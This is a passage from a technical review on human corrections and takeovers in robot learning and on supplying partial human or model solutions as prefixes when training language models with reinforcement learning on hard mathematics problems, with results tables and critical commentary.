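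The square appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make mistakes and leaves more steps for each mistake to spoil. A policy that makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps and never recovers spoils an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, almost four times as many. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not improve a policy. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy did not improve when it was trained on more of a human player's laps, because the laps were nearly identical and it learned little from them about getting back from the edge.

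### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
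4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the program keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the policy controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest, giving the policy one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy takes $T$ such changes, so the total increase is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the policy still errs once in 1,000 steps and a mistake adds a cost of at most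 three steps, this part of the bound is 0.3 for the 100-step task and 0.6 for the 200-step task, so it now only doubles when the length doubles.

The result depends on several assumptions. The error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to the states the learner reaches, so the policy must be able to match the expert in all of them. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If recovery is impossible, as when the robot has dropped a glass, $u$ may be as large as the whole task, which brings back the quadratic growth. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The guarantee for DAgger relies on a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't satisfy, so for modern robots the bound is only a guide.

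### Letting the person decide when to step in

In DAgger, the expert has to say what they would have done while the robot is in control, which is awkward when decisions come several times a second. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches, takes control when they think it necessary, and then hands it back. The robot is trained to copy what the person did. The person also influences where practice continues, because the robot resumes from wherever the takeover left it.

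A training program can use the same takeover in quite different ways:

| How the program treats a takeover | What training does with it | What the person has to do well |
|---|---|---|
| As a better action | Copies the person's actions | Perform the task |
| As a sign that the preceding action was bad | Penalizes that action | Step in at the right moments |
| As experience for reinforcement learning | Stores what happened and scores it with the task's own reward | Bring the robot to states worth practising from |

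In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment rather than avoid the situation. RLIF instead assigns a reward of −1 to the step before each takeover and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Earlier actions that lead to a takeover are also penalized, but less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an action that reliably leads to a takeover three seconds later receives about three-quarters of the full penalty.

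RLIF is a borderline case of reward-based human feedback. It counts under the definition of Kaufmann and colleagues, because the takeovers define the agent's objective. But a takeover also moves the robot to a new state, which a score does not. RLIF has the usual weakness of learned objectives, because a robot that fails without anyone stepping in receives no penalty.

In simulation, RLIF did well even with poor helpers. In one test with a two-legged walker, the simulated expert reached only about 20 per cent of a reference score, while HG-DAgger ended at 12 per cent and RLIF at 103 per cent. However, the expert decided when to step in using a separate estimate of how good each action was, and that estimate could be much better than the expert's own walking. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF reached only 19 per cent. On a real robot with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20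 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success.

### Assembling a computer and a shelf

Where the task has a reward of its own, takeovers don't have to supply one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL, which learns each skill directly on the robot:

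1. An operator steers the robot through successes and failures, and the researchers train a classifier to recognize success from camera images. Recording the examples takes about five minutes. The agent is rewarded only when the classifier detects success, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, starting each episode with its hand at a random place in a set area. A script or the operator puts the parts back between episodes.
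4. The operator watches and takes over with a hand-held 3D controller when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it cannot get out of.
5. The program keeps demonstrations and takeovers in one table and all the experience from practice, including the takeovers, in another. It takes half of every training batch from each.

As with Sophy's separate tables, this keeps the human data at a fixed share of training.

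Luo, Xu and colleagues compared the system with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of episodes and roughly the same number of takeovers. The table shows six of the twelve skills.

| Skill | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
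| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 tests of every skill, while imitation averaged 49.7 per cent. A perfect score in 100 tests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Two of the twelve comparisons, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, are less direct because live corrections were impractical and the imitation policy only copied demonstrations. Without those two skills, imitation averaged 54 per cent. When three skills were chained to assemble an IKEA shelf, HIL-SERL succeeded in ten out of ten attempts and imitation in one.

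The comparison holds human effort roughly constant, but HIL-SERL also had the success classifier and learned from its own attempts. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning achieves much better results with the same human help. The gain in speed comes from discounting, which makes a reward worth more the sooner the agent receives it, while training a policy to copy a person does not reward moving faster than that person did.

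To test whether the takeovers were necessary, the researchers removed them for three skills and supplied 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for the pan. With no human data, the robot learned none of the three. These runs don't show whether the takeovers helped through the person's actions or through the states those actions led to. To separate the two, the robot would have to practise from those states without learning from the person's movements.

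In the skills that Luo, Xu and colleagues plotted, the share of each episode under human control fell to zero as training went on, and the remaining corrections became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the operator had to keep stepping in. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the agent then overestimates the value of its states and training can become unstable. Presumably the agent learns high values for states from which it could not have succeeded without the person's help.

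### Learning from the moments without a takeover

An operator who leaves the controls alone is also giving information, since they would probably have stepped in if the robot had seemed about to fail. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this by modelling the decision to intervene. Their example is a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and more likely if they expect the robot to hit it. In the model, a person who would take action $a_h$ in state $s$ steps in with probability

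$$P = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \bar{Q}(s) - c\big).$$

$Q(s,a_h)$ is the value of the person's own action, $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If $c$ is 1 and the person expects the robot to do as well as they would, they step in 16 per cent of the time. If they expect its action to be worth 3 less than their own, they step in 98 per cent of the time.

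The program trains the robot's policy together with a second network that represents what the person expects the robot to do. It adjusts both until together they predict when the person stepped in and what they did. When the person doesn't step in, the program treats that as evidence that the actions they expected from the robot were nearly as good as their own.

In a physical test, a robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 recordings, could not do it. After four rounds of three corrected attempts each, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods made little progress. MILE also matched or beat the other methods in simulation, but the simulated person followed MILE's model of when to step in, which favours it.

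Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to correct the robot as they saw fit. The participants intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and the model predicted when they would do so better than an ordinary classifier or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. However, the model accounts only for the current moment, while a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes that the person knows what the robot is about to do. It also doesn't distinguish a distracted operator from a satisfied one, since neither intervenes.

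### Putting things back, and putting them in order

Even a robot that needs no corrections needs someone to put the parts back after each attempt. The usual way to avoid this is to train a second policy that undoes the task, so a robot learning to close a door also learns to open it. Earlier methods trained this second policy to return to the task's ordinary starting point. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduced MEDAL, which trains it to return to the whole range of states in a few human demonstrations, including some close to the goal.

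MEDAL builds on Kakade and Langford's result that training goes best when it starts from states resembling those an optimal policy visits. A second policy brings the robot to such states. A classifier learns to distinguish the states this policy reaches from demonstration states, and the policy earns more reward the harder they are to tell apart. The robot thus moves itself to starting points that a simulator would load directly, much as a guide policy does. On the hardest of three simulated tasks, MEDAL's success rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than that of the other methods, which failed completely. MEDAL cannot help with irreversible tasks, such as cutting a cable.

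Dai, Keyser and Losey (2025), in *Prepare Before You Act*, change the starting point when the robot is in use. People often tidy a scene before they begin, for instance by moving a box that hides the cup they want. The method, called ReSET (a different system from the RESET that builds simulators), learns this from videos of people using their own hands:

1. One network scores how ready the scene is. It learns from the order of the frames, on the assumption that a scene gets easier as the person tidies it.
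2. If the scene is not ready, a second network predicts how points on the objects should move.
3. A third network converts that prediction into a robot movement: picking up and placing, pushing or pulling, or rotating. It learns from recordings of a person steering the robot around without any particular task.
4. Once the score passes a threshold, the ordinary policy performs the task.

Most of the method's theoretical support comes from a bound on the policy's error in new situations. The bound shrinks as the starting states become less varied, but Dai and colleagues point out that less variety is not enough. For example, always putting the cup in the same spot behind the box would reduce variety, and the robot still couldn't see the cup. People's videos are useful because people tidy in ways that make the task easier.

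With 20 demonstrations per task, ReSET did better than the same policy without tidying on all four tasks, each tested in 15 scenes. About 80 per cent of those scenes differed from anything in the demonstrations. Without tidying, the policy needed at least 70 demonstrations to match ReSET, which take an hour or more to record. Dai and colleagues put ReSET's additional data at about 10 minutes of video and 20 minutes of robot recordings. Its 20 demonstrations would take around 17 more minutes at the same rate, so ReSET saves only a modest amount of time on a single task, but it saves more if several tasks share the robot recordings.

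### Corrections for general-purpose robot models

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each skill. Since 2025, much of the work on takeovers has moved to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained one of these models to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

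In the RECAP method, the robot attempts a task, an operator may take over during the attempt, and a person labels the result. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The program marks an action as positive if it turned out sufficiently better than predicted, and as negative otherwise. The model trains on all the actions with their marks, and in use it receives the positive mark as an input. Actions from takeovers always get the positive mark, which is reasonable only if people correct the robot well.

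For boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the original rate after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised output by 50 per cent. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much the takeovers contributed. Amin and colleagues regard takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot something it would not have tried. They found that stepping in disrupts the robot's work, that its quality is uneven even when experts do it, and that it does little to improve finer points such as speed.

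A correction can also be ambiguous. If a person tilts a mug upright while moving it to the left, the recording doesn't show which change mattered. *BEE* (2026) estimates this from how consistent the corrections are. It keeps the robot close to the human correction in directions where people correct it the same way each time, and gives it more freedom in directions where the corrections vary. *OopsieRecover* (2026) asks the person to add a verbal description of the intended behaviour. A vision-language model proposes explanations, such as "don't tilt the mug while placing it", and the system turns them into penalties that apply only in the relevant part of the task.

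Several groups now train one model on the experience of many robots. *SOP* (2026) built a shared training system for this and ran it with both HG-DAgger and RECAP. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A single model averaged 95 per cent success, typically after a few hours of practice. Takeovers were optional, so the result cannot be credited to them alone. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improves a model shared by 96 robots using only a record of how each attempt turned out, with no new demonstrations or corrections.

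### Attention, delay and unseen cases

The main drawback of takeovers is that they require a person's attention. Training the ten HIL-SERL skills with live corrections took 21.5 hours in total, with an operator present to correct the robot and sometimes reset the parts. That is little time for ten reliable skills in a factory, but each new skill requires more of it, and one person cannot watch 96 robots at once.

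Delay matters most when the program copies the person, as with the driver who brakes at the last moment. Even with reinforcement learning, a late takeover may come after the damage is done. But if the person steps in too early, the robot never learns whether it could have recovered by itself.

Takeovers are also limited to situations that come up while someone is watching. A two-hour session of 20-second attempts contains 360 episodes, so a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes has less than a 4 per cent chance of appearing. In the same two hours, 96 robots would together encounter it three or four times on average, most likely with nobody watching. Even when watching, operators can react only to faults they notice, so a robot that slightly bends a contact pin while inserting a card may never be corrected.

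For these cases, a person has to set up the situation on purpose. Luo, Xu and colleagues did this in testing by forcing the grippers open in the middle of a task and filming the robot as it picked the part up again. Amin and colleagues did it in training. Their robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so they began every episode with the shirt laid out in a way that tended to cause this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. The test shows that this kind of practice can remove a known fault, but it used only one orange shirt in one fixed arrangement and took 1,200 attempts on a physical robot.

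## Human-written partial solutions for hard mathematics problems

Written mathematics is one of the easiest settings in which to choose an agent's starting point, because a language model that goes wrong in a long calculation can restart from the text up to its last correct line, whereas a robot that folds a shirt badly needs someone to lay the shirt out again. Since 2025, several groups have used the opening lines of known solutions to train models on problems the models almost never solve unaided.

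### A half-written answer is a state

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the problem and the text so far, which together form the state, and each action adds a token to that text. If someone writes the first lines of a solution, called a *prefix*, and the model continues from there, the episode starts in a later state. This reset is exact and requires only the computation needed to process the prefix.

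The reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, but a solution that starts well and ends in a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *BREAD* that a prefix helps because the model is more likely to get all the remaining steps right when there are fewer of them. Salimans and Chen gave much the same explanation with the blind cliff walk.

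With real solutions, a model's success rate may not rise steadily as it sees more of the solution. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, gave a model longer and longer prefixes of solutions to five problems. Its success rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. Even when Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, gave a model complete solutions to hard problems, it still got about a fifth of the answers wrong.

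### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, often eight, and each answer gets a score called its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its reward is 7/8 above the average and each of the others is 1/8 below it. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are correct.

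Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a correct answer, so the model writes 1,000 answers on average for each group it can learn from. A prefix that raises the chance of success per attempt to 20 per cent raises the chance for the group to about 83 per cent.

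The problem is common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a popular set of about 17,000 training problems. It produced a correct answer to fewer than half, even with 32 attempts at each.

### Starting from a human solution

Their method, *privileged on-policy exploration* (POPE), gives the model part of a human solution during training only. It works as follows:

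1. The researchers collect problems that the model fails in all of 128 attempts, with up to about 32,000 tokens for each attempt. They used 256 such problems.
2. For each problem, they try prefixes of a human-written solution at several evenly spaced lengths. They keep the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
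3. They put the problem and the prefix into the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it from where it stops.
4. The model trains on equal numbers of guided problems and bare ones, meaning the same problems without the prefix.

Training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the model writes, so the model never learns to imitate the human text. Starting from a partial solution in the prompt also constrains the model less than a reset in a game does, because the model can rework or restate earlier steps before moving on.

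The model can sometimes solve a problem that it has already failed 128 times. A problem that it solves once in 200 attempts on average has about an even chance of passing this filter by failing all 128 attempts. When the untrained model tried the selected problems again, it solved 0.6 per cent of them on the first new attempt.

### The alternatives that Qu and colleagues tried

One standard remedy for poor exploration is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for choosing its tokens more randomly. With this bonus, the model solved hardly more of the hard problems than it did with ordinary training, and its choices became so random that it did not recover. Letting each update raise the probability of rare successful tokens by a larger amount had much the same result.

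They also tried rewarding the model for any success in $k$ tries, to encourage varied attempts. Performance fell as $k$ increased. This objective still needs at least one success to learn from, and it narrows the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers.

When the researchers added 256 easier problems, which the model solved about 30 per cent of the time, progress on the hard set was faster at first but levelled off below the result of training on hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed learning badly.

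Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which a network keeps improving on tasks that already bring reward and neglects the others. Kakade and Langford's two-state example shows a similar pattern, but in ray interference the tasks also compete for the same weights.

Finally, they trained the model to reproduce the full human solutions. Its first-try success on the hard problems was 2.0 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, it scored 33.9 per cent, down from 48.1 per cent before this training. Human solutions are written in a very different style from the long, exploratory reasoning these models produce. Copying the solutions disrupted that reasoning, though they were useful as starting points. Hosu and Rebedea's Atari agent likewise seemed to gain more from starting at saved moments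 than from recorded moves.

### What the prefixes added

The table gives success rates in per cent, all measured without a prefix. Training used the hard problems but not AIME 2025 or HMMT 2025, which is a harder student competition.

| Training problems | Hard set, first try | Hard set, any of 16 tries | AIME 2025, first try | HMMT 2025, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
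| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with prefixes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

When the training set contained only hard problems, prefixes raised the share solved within 16 tries by about 10 percentage points. First-try success rose by only two points, so many of the newly solved problems remained difficult for the model. Prefixes helped more when the training set also contained easy problems, as most real training sets do. With 1,000 easy problems, first-try success on the hard set was 14.0 per cent with prefixes and 2.2 per cent without.

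The paper's summary highlights a score of 58 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 48 per cent for the untrained model. The same training mix without prefixes reached 57.2 per cent, so most of that gain came from the easy problems. The remaining difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. The HMMT results are better evidence that prefixes help. With 1,000 easy problems in training, adding prefixes raised the share of problems solved within 16 tries from 60.1 to 70.4 per cent.

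The model has only 4 billion parameters and is much weaker than frontier models. These problems were hard for this model, and a stronger model would need a different set.

### Why practice with a prefix can help without it

At test time the model receives no prefix, so it has to reach the useful idea by itself. According to Qu and colleagues, guided practice helps with this because it teaches the model to finish from a good intermediate state. When the model later attempts the problem without a prefix, it only has to reach such a state. Salimans and Chen's agent learned *Montezuma's Revenge* in a similar way, but the agent's starting point moved back step by step, while POPE uses one fixed prefix for each problem.

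Qu and colleagues think the gap is small enough to cross because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. In a guided attempt, the model may restate the problem, check the supplied lines or rederive them, so it also practises from states close to the beginning, which it can reach without help.

To test this, they told the model to use the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the bare ones. This is what their explanation predicts, although the instruction may also have changed the training in other ways, for instance by making the guided problems so easy that the model had less to learn from them.

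Setlur and colleagues argue that joining a learned ending to a new beginning cannot fully explain the improvement. When they trained a model only on problems with prefixes, its success on problems without prefixes still rose. When all the prefixes were very long, the improvement took much longer but was measurable after 800 updates. A neural network can improve in this way because the same weights produce both the opening and the ending, whereas a policy stored as a table could not.

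The researchers also tracked which ideas the model used on one hard problem. At first, about 90 per cent of its guided answers mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. During training that share fell, and the model more often used Dirichlet's theorem, which had initially appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Its answers to the bare problem, which it had never practised on, changed in the same way. The model had therefore learned something other than the human or machine solution it was given. However, the researchers identified ideas by searching for keywords, and only for two problems.

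Another experiment trained the model on one problem while the prompt contained a different problem and its full solution. When the same strategy could solve both, training raised success within four tries to 63 per cent on the practised problem and 60 per cent on the one in the prompt. Ordinary training on the practised problem alone reached 18 per cent. An unrelated problem in the prompt brought no such gain. Transfer thus seems to depend on how much the guided and unguided reasoning have in common, which is compatible with Qu and colleagues' test.

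Xia and colleagues make this idea precise. Take the correct answers that the model writes with a hint, and compare how probable each is with the hint and without it. The average logarithm of that ratio is the *hint reliance*, $\rho$. If $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint and $p$ the rate without it, then

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}.$$

Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate to 20 per cent. If the correct answers are typically 2.7 times as likely with the hint as without it, $\rho$ is 1 and the model must already solve the problem without the hint at least 7 per cent of the time. If they are typically 200 times as likely, this lower bound falls to 0.1 per cent. Training on answers that depend so heavily on the hint is less likely to help the model solve problems without it.

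### How much of the solution to show

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts if the prefix is so short that they all still fail or so long that they all succeed. With a success rate of $p$, the rewards in a group have a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. Koprulu and colleagues used this score to rank traffic scenes.

POPE fixes the prefix length before training. PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, cuts each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 per cent of its length and trains on all three versions as well as the problem alone. With either method, a prefix that was suitable at the start can give too much help as the model improves.

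BREAD searches during training for how much of an expert solution to supply. If every answer in an ordinary group is wrong, it supplies the first half of the solution and tries again. It lengthens this prefix if all the new answers are wrong and shortens it if all are correct. It divides each solution into ten pieces and halves the remaining range each time, so the search takes at most about four extra groups.

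Zhang and colleagues tested BREAD on a 3-billion-parameter model. On one set of mathematics problems, BREAD reached 64.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.5 for GRPO and 53.7 for imitation of the expert solutions followed by GRPO. On an easier set, imitation followed by GRPO did as well as BREAD. They also trained on a few hundred questions that the model had failed three times even after imitation training. Accuracy on similar held-out questions rose steadily with BREAD but barely rose with the other methods.

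AdaBack, a 2025 method, also looks for the shortest useful part of a human solution as training proceeds. Setlur and colleagues consider it hard to scale to large datasets and to models that write very long answers. Qu and colleagues suggest that such models need less adjustment because they return to earlier steps on their own.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, disagrees about the value of adjustment. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, measures the success rate every ten updates and changes the prefix length to keep that rate near 50 per cent. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. In roughly the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to nothing. The table compares ways of setting the prefix length on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with equal training compute.

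| Prefix length | First-try success on new problems |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 30.1% |
| Fixed for each problem | 36.2% |
| Fixed for each problem, then shrunk to zero | 38.7% |
| Shrunk to zero on one schedule for all problems | 36.8% |
| Adjusted towards 50% success, same for all problems | 45.3% |
| Adjusted towards 50% success, longer for harder problems | 48.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so adjusting the length clearly helped, but the extra allowance for harder problems may not have. Targets between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent gave similar results, and even a target of 12.5 per cent scored 41.9, more than any of the unadjusted methods.

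Prefixed attempts are shorter, so the adjusted method made about two passes through the problems in the time GRPO made one. GRPO still did worse when run for as many updates. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to choose the initial lengths, and Beliaev has not released the training code.

### Whether the solution has to come from a person

POPE, AdaBack and QuestA, another method from 2025, use human solutions. QuestA adds hints from these solutions to the problem. BREAD's expert solutions can come from a larger model. The reference solutions in Beliaev's experiments came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

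PrefixRL needs no outside expert. The model attempts each hard problem repeatedly until it solves it once, and the opening of that answer supplies the prefixes. Setlur and colleagues applied this to 1,000 problems and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first trained to reason at length. PrefixRL reached a given success rate on those problems with half the computation of the strongest alternative, even including the computation used to find the first successes. That alternative trained the model to imitate the same successful answers before reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL raised first-try success from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent.

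The Llama model did about as well with prefixes from a Qwen model as with its own. Beliaev also found little difference between sources, with 48.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 46.2 per cent for solutions found by repeated sampling. Together, these results suggest that a solution's correctness matters more than its source, though neither experiment included human solutions.

Before a model can use its own solution to a problem, it has to find one, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average at a success rate of $p$. For a problem it solves once in a million attempts, that means generating a million long answers. A human-written solution avoids this search, and most training problems already come with one.

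The model's own answers have a different advantage. Setlur and colleagues prove a bound on how far PrefixRL falls short of the best policy. Part of that bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of updates and $K$ measures how far the source of the prefixes is from the untrained model. If the model found its successes within $R$ attempts per problem, $K$ grows only with the logarithm of $R$. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million therefore only doubles it. A human solution may be much further from anything the model would write, so the same guarantee would be weaker. The proof uses an idealized form of the algorithm, and POPE's results show that human prefixes can still work well in practice.

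Hints can also be more general than the first lines of a solution. *KnowRL* (2026) distinguishes prefixes from hints that give concepts or principles. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write such hints after seeing the reference solution and one of the first model's failed attempts. The second model earns more reward when the first model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers and its answers rely little on the hint. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, the second model suggested describing the intersection with a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the penalty for reliance, it wrote a hint six times as long that set up the equations.

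On a 7-billion-parameter model, the shorter hints produced an average score of 44.2 per cent across six mathematics tests, compared with 42.7 for hints trained without the penalty and 41.1 for GRPO. Each update took about 2.6 times as long as with GRPO. The method still needs a reference solution, but the person who wrote it does not have to decide which part would help.

### Tests in which prefixes helped little

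Agrawal and colleagues object that training with a prefix teaches the model to solve guided problems, although it has to solve unguided ones in use. They construct a small example in which the best policy for the guided version is useless on the original. The objection is weaker when training also includes unguided problems, as in POPE and PrefixRL. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for such a mixture is also best for the unguided problems, as long as the prefixes come from correct solutions that the model can produce. But training on the two kinds of problem can still conflict before the model reaches that policy.

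Agrawal and colleagues' method, OC-GRPO, weights each token by its probability without the guidance divided by its probability with it. In the idealized version, which weights whole answers, a guided success counts on average for $p/q$ of its usual weight, where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates without and with guidance. If a prefix raises the success rate from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent, a success counts on average for 1/200 of its usual weight and a failure for about 1.25 times its usual weight.

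The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 model on hard problems, using their own versions of the earlier methods. The table shows the average first-try success rate on three sets of new problems.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
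| OC-GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

The earlier prefix methods brought small gains on the largest model and almost none on the others, where PrefixRL and BREAD scored slightly below GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble carrying skill over from guided to unguided problems, but their results on the training problems suggest a different explanation. POPE raised the 3-billion-parameter model's first-try success on those problems to 6.1 per cent, compared with 1.0 for GRPO and 1.3 for OC-GRPO. If those tests used no prefixes, as seems likely, the skill did carry over to unguided versions of the practised problems but not to new ones. The results for the two smaller models come from single training runs, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

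Beliaev, by contrast, found a larger gain on the smaller model. His method outscored GRPO by 22 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 9 points on a 4-billion-parameter one. The studies differ in their models, training problems and tests, and Beliaev's method adjusts the prefixes during training and removes them by the end. Small models can therefore benefit from prefixes, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

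Two other comparisons from 2026 are also unfavourable. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier method that adds hints from a stronger model averaged slightly less than GRPO on mathematics, with 21.5 against 21.9 per cent on one model and 41.0 against 41.1 on another. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that prefixes put the model in states it may be unable to reach alone. In their tests, Prefix-RFT averaged 25.5 per cent on reasoning with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 27.9 for GRPO, but it did slightly better than GRPO on tasks in simulated households and science laboratories.

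Prefix-RFT also trains the model to imitate the supplied text, which POPE is designed to avoid, so its result is weak evidence of how well prefixes work purely as starting points. Wang and colleagues instead propose guiding the choice of every token. The student picks only from tokens that are likely under both its own predictions and those of a teacher model that has seen the solution. This method averaged 32.0 per cent on the same tests.

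### Tasks without a checkable answer

All these methods need a program that can check the final answer, which isn't available for a summary or a piece of advice. Dataset Reset Policy Optimization, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses resets with a learned reward model instead. The language model starts from a partial answer in a human-labelled dataset and writes the rest, and the reward model scores the result.

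Starting from text that people have already judged reduces the coverage problem of learned rewards, but the model's continuation can still move away from that text. Setlur and colleagues note that this earlier work did not count the resources needed to obtain its data. These are harder to avoid here than in mathematics, where a model can find its own correct solutions if a program checks them. Without such a check, people have to supply the judgements.
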